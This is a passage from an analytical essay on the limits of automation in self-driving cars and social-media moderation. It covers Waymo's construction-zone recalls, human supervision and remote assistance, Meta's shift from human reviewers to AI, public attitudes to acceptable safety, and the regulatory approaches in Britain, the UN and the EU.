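Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks followed this pattern. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, eight days after another had done the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given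 too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo could also correct all its driverless cars quickly. It began installing new software on 16 June, and every car had it by 29 June, sooner than anyone could have retrained 3,871 human drivers.

But on 5 November three Waymos entered another active closure, on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways from 11 November because of "recurring incursions". Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then stopped it in all five, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its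 self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The November fault may differ from the earlier ones, since Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances". Construction zones are a single item on a list of hazards, but road crews can lay them out in many different ways.

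On Facebook, one person's mistake can spread in the same way. In September 2020 a user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of officers beating someone. Meta later added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and in January 2022 its matching software removed the post and other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 98% of the appeals. The Oversight Board found that Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

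Meta could have stopped the removals by deleting one entry, but it treated each successful appeal as a separate mistake. It later began testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the common cause of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

Averages can hide this kind of failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals during "a very brief period" in late 2025. In the previous quarter, Meta had wrongly removed about 52.7 million items from Facebook and Instagram, according to figures in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. At that rate, doubling the mistakes for one day would add more than half a million wrongful removals but raise the quarterly total by only about 1%. An assessor should therefore ask for error figures for the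 worst day as well as the average.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a bug that reduced enforcement against organised hate on Facebook. Users notice when a bug removes their posts, but appeals could not have revealed this one because the posts were still up.

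## Does keeping people in the process close the gap?

Companies in both fields often respond to such failures by promising to keep people involved. The four-step argument also relies on people. Unless someone who looks at the individual case can supply the standard or the evidence that the software lacks, the argument counts against systems with human involvement as well as fully automated ones. Whether a person can supply what is missing depends largely on whether the right cases reach them in time.

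### Drivers who only watch

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The car had level 2 automation, so Huang had to supervise the software while it steered. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he was "not paying attention to the road". Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who study how people work with automation, replied in Communications of the ACM that such drivers were not solely to blame, because decades of research had made their inattention foreseeable.

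Canellas and Haga say engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine for long. Someone who only watches loses track of the traffic, has almost nothing to do for hours, and then has far too much to do within seconds. They compare the job to a group assignment where only your teammate has the instructions, but you may have to take over and finish it without warning, and you're at fault if it fails.

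Supervising a self-driving car gets harder as the software improves, because the driver has to step in less often. In the 2017 figures that net.wars cited, Uber's test cars needed a human to step in about every 0.8 miles and Waymo's about every 5,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about once every two minutes for an Uber driver and once every 200 hours for a Waymo driver.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that testing also increases the share of faults that safety drivers in test cars miss, because engineers correct the faults the drivers notice. Suppose a car starts with 80 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and testing removes 72 of the obvious ones but only 2 of the subtle ones. Safety drivers could easily spot 80 of the original 100 faults, but only 8 of the remaining 26.

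People also tend to accept what a machine tells them. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this automation bias with a driver who misses an obstacle because the car gave no warning, but who would have seen it in an ordinary car. They cite a study of health software in which operators made such errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they didn't trust the technology, so telling drivers to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

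At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. Research reviewed by Bloomfield and colleagues suggests that drivers can do this comfortably in 8 to 10 seconds. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 245 to 305 metres in that time. The software can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a ladder falling off the van in front. At level 2, the driver may get no notice at all.

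### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers, a human supervisor can absorb the blame for a crash and so protect the technology and the company that made it.

Five days before Huang's death, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its safety drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

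If a company attributes crashes to driver error and leaves them out of the software's record, the system looks safer than it is, even when the driver was looking at a phone and deserves some of the blame. An assessor should judge the car and driver together, assuming the driver is only as attentive as ordinary drivers are. A level 2 car that is safe only with a perfectly alert driver would fail that test.

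### Help from a distance

Driverless cars have no supervising driver, but they sometimes send requests for help to remote workers. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which the worker gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which the worker steers and brakes. With remote assistance, the software keeps driving. The worker doesn't have to stay alert for a rare emergency, because the job begins when a request arrives, and the car can often wait for the answer.

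This largely avoids the attention problem, but the car has to detect when it needs help. If a Waymo failed to recognise a freeway construction zone, there would have been nothing to trigger a request for help. The remote worker also has to answer correctly. In the school-bus case of January 2026, the software correctly hesitated, but the worker gave a wrong answer that led to the violation.

A sudden rush of questions can also overwhelm the workers. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers will be busy at any moment. If a power cut makes every car ask a question every five minutes, the company needs 100 workers. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when an outage knocked out traffic lights. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation caused a backlog,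 and the delays added to the congestion.

### Before, after or on appeal

A platform has more choice than a taxi company about when to involve people. Reviewers can look at a post before the software acts, check a sample of the software's decisions afterwards, or wait for users to appeal.

Having people review flagged posts before they are removed can prevent wrongful removals. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Reviewers catch 80 of the 100 mistakes but also wrongly clear 45 real violations, so the platform removes 20 posts by mistake. If the reviewers can see the software's decision and tend to agree with it, they might catch only 30 mistakes, and the platform would wrongly remove 70 posts even though a person had approved every removal. Reviewers also never see the violations that the software failed to flag.

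Human moderators could not review every video before it is published. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to company figures cited in *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023). Watching it all as it arrived would keep 30,000 people busy around the clock.

Sampling takes much less work. If about 9% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually estimate that rate to within two percentage points, whether the platform removed a million posts or a billion. But if only one removal in a thousand is in Amharic, the sample will contain about one Amharic post, so the platform has to sample each language separately to learn how well its software handles the smaller ones. Sampling also doesn't help people whose posts fall outside the sample, unless the platform uses what it learns to find similar mistakes.

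Appeals help individual users, but only those who know about a decision and contest it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received roughly nine complaints for every hundred removals in the EU. Appeals are also usually decided under the same rule as the original decision, which is why the Kenyan user's appeal over "tugeges" failed. Only the Oversight Board, which could question the list of slurs itself, got the comment restored.

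### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

In 2025, Meta said it would use less human review where better models could do the work, and focus its experts on its "most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement". *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026), published on 19 March, announced that over the next few years Meta would introduce more advanced AI systems as they passed its tests, and rely less on outside contractors. These included staff at companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

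According to the announcement, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams in one early test, and their error rate was more than 60% lower. Meta said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old systems covered about 80 languages. Meta thought they would suit repetitive reviews of graphic material, and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics.

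Meta said people would still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as reports to the police and rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. It promised that users could still appeal when a post was removed, but did not say that a person would decide those appeals.

Staff cuts followed. In April Meta told employees it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) attributes both decisions to a drive for efficiency and the cost of AI. The cuts reached well beyond moderation, but according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, they included members of the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platform.

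By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned to reach 90% for some types of content, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Employees complained that the change was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denied. Meta had also explored shrinking many teams in its wider business by up to 60% and giving their work to AI, but it dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

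In November several Meta employees told the Guardian their concerns about moderation. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the summary in bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The employees said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. One had tried to raise a problem with a team and found that the whole team had gone. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) adds that, according to one employee, Meta was losing contractors and also full-time staff who handled complex cases. In March, Meta had said it planned to strengthen its specialist team.

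The employees were anonymous, and they gave no error rates. The Guardian also cited the campaign group Repro Uncensored, which had documented 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more reports reaching the group, and Bot Mutiny notes that nobody has shown how many of the takedowns involved AI. Meta said that most of the Brazilian takedowns followed court orders or electoral rules.

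### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta replied that its new systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" on average, in a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It also said that they find 10% more of the posts that break its rules. Meta attributed both figures to its "latest tests", but it had already given them in June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the tests to the period since March.

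"Mistakes" could mean the number of wrongful removals or their share of all removals. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and the AI correctly removes 990 posts, 10% more than the reviewers' 900. If the AI makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, it makes 87. But if its error rate is 13% lower, 8.7% of removals instead of 10%, it makes about 94, because it removes more posts in total. "Mistakes" might also include violations that the reviewers or the AI missed.

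An average can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose 90% of the human mistakes are in English. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than humans in English and 50% more in every other language, it makes 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87), and both Meta and its employees would be right.

Meta could settle this by publishing results for each language and type of violation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7%, it would have to check about 7,900 removals by people and another 7,900 by the AI. That's easy in English, but in a small language it could be difficult to find enough qualified people to check them.

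The labels matter even more. A fall from 10% to 8.7% is a difference of 13 removals in a thousand, and experienced reviewers can easily disagree about more than that. If reviewers settled each label by majority vote, the AI could score better than individual reviewers just by predicting the majority. It may be good at that, because Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. An outsider would need to know who labelled the test posts, whether they could see the AI's answer, and how often they disagreed.

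Meta's reports show how much labelling can affect a result. In late 2025, its estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta also plans to use AI to help make such estimates. If similar models both moderate posts and label the samples, mistakes they share will not show up in the results.

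A contractor with half a minute per post is also much easier for an AI to outperform than a specialist with ten minutes and a colleague to consult. Meta's figures may be a good reason to replace the contractor, but they don't show that the AI can replace the specialist.

### Accountability for permanent automation

Early in the pandemic, platforms sent moderators home and relied more on software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that this change should be transparent and temporary, and that moderation decisions should be easy to appeal. In July 2026, EFF called automation "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online" and wrote that the question now was under what conditions companies should use it.

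EFF makes eight recommendations. Software should help human moderators rather than replace them. Companies should disclose when they use it and regularly audit it for bias, particularly in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. People should decide appeals promptly, and users should be able to explain the context of their posts. EFF also wants lawmakers to avoid rules that effectively require automated moderation or that dictate design choices to favour particular speech.

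The audits address the weakness that Meta's employees described. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure is several years old and is weak evidence about current language models, but problems with labelled data may have lasted longer. A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, also cited by EFF, found that labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained errors and inconsistencies, partly because companies hired too few annotators who spoke those languages. An audit that relied on the same data would repeat those errors.

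EFF's demands would bring moderation closer to certification, because outsiders could see more of the evidence. But the people who hear appeals and audit for bias would still need a rule to apply, and EFF does not offer a way to settle what counts as hate speech.

### Hard cases and tired people

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), the law professor Tim Wu argues for reserving some decisions for people. He expects machines to handle routine cases under settled rules and people to handle the hard ones, where a rule is unclear, contradicts another rule or conflicts with a wider principle. Software that simply followed the written rules in these cases could produce absurd results. Wu also thinks people may accept a decision more readily from a person than from software, but he calls this advantage fragile because people have got used to software booking their travel and trading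 shares.

If Wu is right about acceptance, people could help make up for the missing standard even when they disagree among themselves. A panel that hears both sides and explains its ruling gives the losing side a procedure they may regard as fair, without having to find the only correct answer. A moderator who clicks "uphold" after a few seconds gives them little reason to think the process fair. Wu warns of systems that keep humans only as "tokens of legitimization".

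His model for the combination is the aircraft autopilot, which does most of the flying and leaves emergencies to the pilot. Canellas and Haga see a warning in aviation. After several fatal accidents, an airline industry task force set up in 1989 questioned whether maximum automation was always appropriate. Pilots also train for emergencies and often have more time than a driver to respond. Moderation is easier in this respect, because a hard case can usually wait. But a person or program still has to recognise that the case is hard, and Meta's software flagged the Pakistani politician's speech 45 times as if it were an ordinary threat.

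Dave Willner is much less impressed by human review. He describes moderators making a thousand decisions a day, which is one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Tired people will apply the rules differently in the afternoon than in the morning, and each time an experienced moderator leaves, a new one has to learn the rules from scratch. He also recalls a test at Facebook in which even 12 experienced employees often disagreed.

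The work also harms the people who do it. The Guardian reported that former moderators in Kenya who took legal action against Meta described severe mental health problems after reviewing graphic content for as little as $1.50 an hour. EFF considers relief for moderators the main benefit of automation, but notes that the people who label training examples have to look at similar material.

Wu's and Willner's arguments are mostly about different jobs. Willner describes production-line work, which Wu would also give to machines. If software took over nine-tenths of a moderator's decisions, the moderator could spend nearly five minutes on each of the rest instead of 29 seconds. If the company then dismissed two-thirds of its moderators, those who stayed would have about a minute and a half per decision. Automation can improve human judgement in hard cases, but only if the company keeps enough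 moderators.

### Which decisions can a machine make in advance?

Chiao and Harel offer a way to decide which cases should go to machines. They imagine a button that painlessly makes an attacker lose interest in hitting someone. Most people would press it. But Canadian law defines assault to include any intentional touching without consent, so a button that prevented every assault would also stop parents from hugging their children and friends from patting each other on the back. A system that prevents such cases in advance can't ignore them the way courts can afterwards.

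They compare prevention with responding afterwards on four grounds:

- how closely the rule fits the harm it is meant to prevent;
- whether wrongly blocking something is worse than wrongly allowing it;
- how much the public gains from seeing and debating individual cases;
- how likely people are to change their minds about the rule.

Blocking posts that urge someone to kill themselves can save a life, and mistakes block little valuable speech. Mistakes are more dangerous with election "misinformation", and Chiao and Harel suggest imagining the filter controlled by people whose views differ greatly from yours. Filters can also stop a rule from improving, because people are less likely to question the rule if they never see what it blocks.

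They conclude that prevention is most appropriate for "tightly specified, high-stakes expressive acts" governed by stable, widely shared norms. But they accept that when there are too many posts for people to review, a filter that sometimes blocks innocent ones may still do less harm overall.

They wrote about speech, but the test also works for driving if "prevention" means programming a car never to do something:

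| Decision | Narrowly specified? | High stakes? | Stable, shared norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block copies of known child abuse images | Yes, once people have chosen the images | Yes | Yes |
| Remove spam | Mostly | Rarely | Yes |
| Remove a possible threat | No | Yes | On the aim, but not on each post |
| Remove hate speech | No | Sometimes | No |
| Stop for a school bus with its arm out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
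| Halt fully at an empty all-way stop | Yes | Rarely | Law and custom differ |
| Merge into dense traffic | No | Yes | Varies by place |

Known child abuse images and school buses clearly qualify. Spam falls short only because the stakes are low, which also means that mistakes do little harm and there is little reason to involve people. Stopping fully at an empty junction is similar, since it takes only a few seconds.

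Threats and merging are harder, because the stakes are high and the rule is vague. A platform can hide a possible threat until someone has read it, though this may mean briefly hiding a joke. A car halfway into a merge can't wait for a remote worker, so people have to decide beforehand how large a gap it needs, and a court may have to decide afterwards whether they chose well.

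## How safe must a system be, and who decides?

Whoever decides how large a gap a merging car needs also decides how much risk everyone else on the road must accept. Engineers can estimate the crash rate for a given gap, but they can't work out from that estimate which crash rate is low enough. Psychologists have asked the public, while lawmakers in Britain, the EU and the UN have written their own answers.

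### What people ask of a driverless car

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a driverless taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first of three studies, 1,745 people answered on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average human driver) to 100% (no accidents). Half were asked instead about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average human driver.

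Most people also rated their own driving highly. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Most people could be right about this, because a few bad drivers can cause a large share of crashes. If 10 drivers in every 100 caused every crash, the other 90 would be right to think that crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. The second study avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which can't be true of most people.

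In the third study, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants ranked their own driving lower, at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and also demanded less of human taxi drivers. But their demands of driverless cars hardly changed. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

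Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, used a method that didn't require anyone to name a threshold. They asked some people in South Korea and China about traffic with human drivers and others about traffic with driverless cars. Each person rated the acceptability of a list of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then fitted a curve to each group's answers and calculated what level of risk a given share of the group would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers but only 2.2 from driverless cars, so they implicitly wanted the cars to be about 4.5 times as safe. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the results were:

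| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times as safe | 3.5 times as safe |
| Injury | 4.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Death | 5.5 times | 4.7 times |

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) had already used the Chinese data, which came from a survey of 499 people, so only the Korean data provided a new test.

These ratios compare two imagined kinds of traffic. Real traffic killed about 85 people per million a year in South Korea and 188 in China, so half the participants in each country rejected the risk they already lived with. Compared with the actual death rate, the Korean participants wanted driverless cars to be 38 times as safe, and the Chinese 376 times. Yet most of them presumably kept using the roads. Their answers are evidence that they would hold a machine to a higher standard than a person, but weaker evidence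 of exactly how much risk they would accept.

In a follow-up, the researchers told 120 young Koreans that a driverless taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 out of 10, the same score other students had given a taxi with an average human driver. An earlier group had given 4.0 to a driverless taxi that was only as safe as a human driver, so making the car five times as safe raised its score by about 0.6 points. The researchers didn't test a car that was twice as safe, which might have scored almost as well.

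Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. That would meet the level of safety demanded for injuries in both countries. The cars have not driven far enough to show whether the same is true for deaths.

The two teams also asked different questions. Shariff and his colleagues asked whether people would ride in the car, and someone who wouldn't can travel another way. A regulator has to decide whether to allow the car on the road, which also affects pedestrians who never chose it. People could reasonably set a lower safety standard for permitting a car than for riding in one, or a higher standard if they expected to share its risks without the benefits.

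### Is it a double standard?

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), thinks these demands lead to deaths. He recalls the power cut in San Francisco that left Waymos stuck at junctions where the traffic lights were out. The delays made the news, although none of the cars crashed. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and most of these deaths get little news coverage. Slotkin argues that people compare new technology with an idealised version of themselves, and that this slows the adoption of cars that would save lives.

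People underestimate the harm human drivers do. In a British survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was less than half the official figure.

But the third American study counts against Slotkin's explanation, because people who became more modest about their own driving still demanded just as much of driverless cars. Shariff and his colleagues suggest another cause, betrayal aversion, in which people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment they cite, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance, because the second also had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may therefore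 make people react worse to each crash.

Some of the double standard is also reasonable. San Franciscans were complaining about blocked roads during an emergency, and a low injury rate doesn't address that complaint. A single software fault can stop hundreds of cars at once, which rarely happens with human drivers. A city can ask for something better than human driving before it lets a new company in, even if it has lived with dangerous human drivers for a century.

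Whether launching driverless cars early saves lives depends on how people react to early crashes. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city. Driverless cars could replace them all now and reduce deaths by 20%, or in five years and reduce them by 80%. If the cars improve at the same pace either way, waiting leads to 100 more deaths. But if early crashes turn the public against the cars and delay the better version by three years, launching now saves 20 lives a year for five years and then loses 80 a year for three, a net loss of 140 lives. A 2017 RAND study estimated that allowing cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones. Both research teams think public reactions could undermine that result, but neither has measured how likely this is.

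### Who should judge a post?

Moderation has no equivalent of "five times as safe", so researchers have compared decision-makers instead. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 93 American Facebook users. Each saw four real posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers chose the decision at random and attributed it to one of four processes: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions, including whether the process was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it, and their answers were added up to a score between 5 and 25.

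The experts scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. The other differences, including the one between experts and contractors, were small enough to be chance. Participants also compared the processes directly:

| Process | Most trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 18% | 36% |
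| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% | 46% |

So people may regard software as neutral without trusting it to decide well. Contractors didn't score clearly higher than the algorithm, which suggests Meta may lose little public acceptance by replacing them with AI. It could lose more if the AI also replaced experts.

Agreement with the outcome mattered more than any of this. Each one-unit increase in agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between the experts and the algorithm. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with the decision, so some of this effect is automatic, but the results were consistent when the researchers analysed each question separately.

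The study was small, and the researchers chose posts that divided opinion. People might accept an algorithm more readily for spam. The participants were also bystanders, and the only explanation they saw for a removal was a brief note of the kind of rule broken. Still, the result points to a difference between the fields. Fewer crashes can persuade a sceptic to accept driverless cars, because the sceptic also thinks crashes are bad. But someone who thinks a moderation rule is wrong won't be persuaded by a system that applies it more accurately, since that system will make more of the decisions they object to.

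### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has written rules for both fields. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore allows for some mistakes. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to set out how to judge safety. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

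In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Among other things, a car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards before they become urgent, behave predictably, and stay within the limits of its design. The consultation closed on 9 September, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

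People had disagreed for years about which standard to use. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three options: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver who is safer than average overall. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

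Some respondents wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving. The government replied that this could delay the cars and their safety benefits, and would go beyond the UN rules. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it. This objection is weak because, according to the consultation paper, no clear definition of careful and competent driving had emerged either. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping. It would compare the software with someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

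The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Trials in Britain will be too small to show soon whether a car meets such a target, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data. The minister would also have to make the decision before the crash count was available.

The draft principles therefore focus on how a car behaves. Developers can test this before release using simulations, test tracks and public roads. But the government assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. Waymo's cars drove well in most respects and still passed stopped school buses, so an examiner could approve a car's general behaviour and miss a serious fault. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the minister to report every year on how the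 authorised vehicles perform.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes what 84 people at six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk thought of the standard. They generally supported it, but only once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. Many found the wording vague. One said there were "15 different opinions about what it means", and another wanted the cars to be better than the top 5% of drivers. Several people who didn't drive thought few drivers around them were careful or competent.

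Participants also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided almost any crash they were shown. If the wider public agrees, it may see each crash as proof that the car failed the standard, even if the fleet as a whole meets it. One non-driver in Leicester disagreed, saying that "we give human drivers a certain level of leniency" and that automated cars deserved the same chance.

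### The UN regulation

The UN regulation of June 2026 uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". The British consultation paper expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Countries that apply it will use it for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before manufacturers can sell it.

Under the regulation, the authority will judge the manufacturer's safety case, which is its argument that the system is safe, and how the manufacturer manages safety. The regulation describes the required level of safety in words but doesn't set a particular crash rate. Britain will first require type approval under the UN rules, then decide under its own Act whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads.

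### Accredited technology

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* comes closer to certifying moderation software. It lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find and quickly remove publicly shared terrorist material, or child sexual abuse material shared publicly or privately. Ofcom can also order a company to do its best to develop or find such technology for child sexual abuse material. Ofcom explains in a consultation annex that a service may use the technology alone or with human moderators, so the law allows full automation here.

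To become accredited, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy* sets out who does what: Ofcom advises on the standards, the Secretary of State approves and publishes them, and Ofcom or someone it appoints then assesses each tool. In February 2026 the system was not yet working. Ofcom had issued no orders because the government had not approved any standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026). The government published them on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

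In its advice that May, Ofcom backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom's technical annexes, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), include a sample application form and questions for the auditor. Under this approach, accreditation would certify a tool's error rate mainly on evidence from its developer.

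Independent tests would give outsiders more reason to trust the result, but they would be hard to arrange for child abuse images because very few people can legally hold such images. For terrorist material, the larger obstacle would be agreeing on the labels, since a news report and a piece of propaganda can contain the same footage.

Even if a tool's error rates were known exactly, the share of its flags that were correct would depend on how common illegal images were on the service using it. Suppose a tool finds 99% of illegal images and wrongly flags one legal image in 10,000. On a service where one upload in 1,000 is illegal, a million uploads would produce 990 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of flags would be correct. If only one upload in 100,000 were illegal, as might be the case on a messaging app used mostly for family photographs, the same number of uploads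 would produce about 10 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so about 9% would be correct. Accrediting the tool wouldn't show whether it was accurate enough for that app, so Ofcom would have to consider that separately before ordering any service to use it.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers much more of what moderators do, including the removal of lawful posts that break only a platform's own rules. It has applied in full since February 2024. Article 15 requires all but the smallest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms must give accuracy figures for each official EU language and, under Article 37, pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the Act.

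Under the Act, companies disclose an error rate and an auditor examines the organisation, but the Act doesn't specify what error rate is acceptable. A platform could report that 30% of its automated removals were mistaken and still meet its duty to report, although that figure might count against it under other duties, such as the duty to reduce serious risks to free expression.

Article 20 deals with individual decisions. Users can complain about a removal, and the response must be supervised by qualified staff and can't rest on automation alone. This guarantees some human involvement, but not that anyone spends much time on each complaint. Facebook received 2.25 million EU complaints in the first half of 2025. Handling them all would take about 40 full-time staff at one minute per complaint, or about 400 at ten minutes.

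Of the four sets of rules, only the British one for accredited technology requires a minimum accuracy:

| Rules | Who checks | What they come closest to certifying | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act | Transport secretary | How a vehicle behaves, based on an argument | Draft principles published |
| UN regulation | National approval authorities | An argument and an organisation | Adopted, due in force in early 2027 |
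| Online Safety Act | Ofcom or its appointee | A tool's error rate | Standards published |
| Digital Services Act | Private auditors | An organisation | In force |

None of them certifies an individual decision in advance. That would be impossible for a car in traffic and would defeat the purpose of automating moderation. Users, regulators and courts can challenge a decision afterwards.

### Choosing which errors to make

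The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks that platforms and regulators should stop judging moderation one post at a time. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) begins with Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks. The ban was meant to stop people from profiting from the pandemic, but Facebook's software also blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while scammers still got their advertisements through. People could have found both kinds of mistake under any rule, because no rule works perfectly at that scale.

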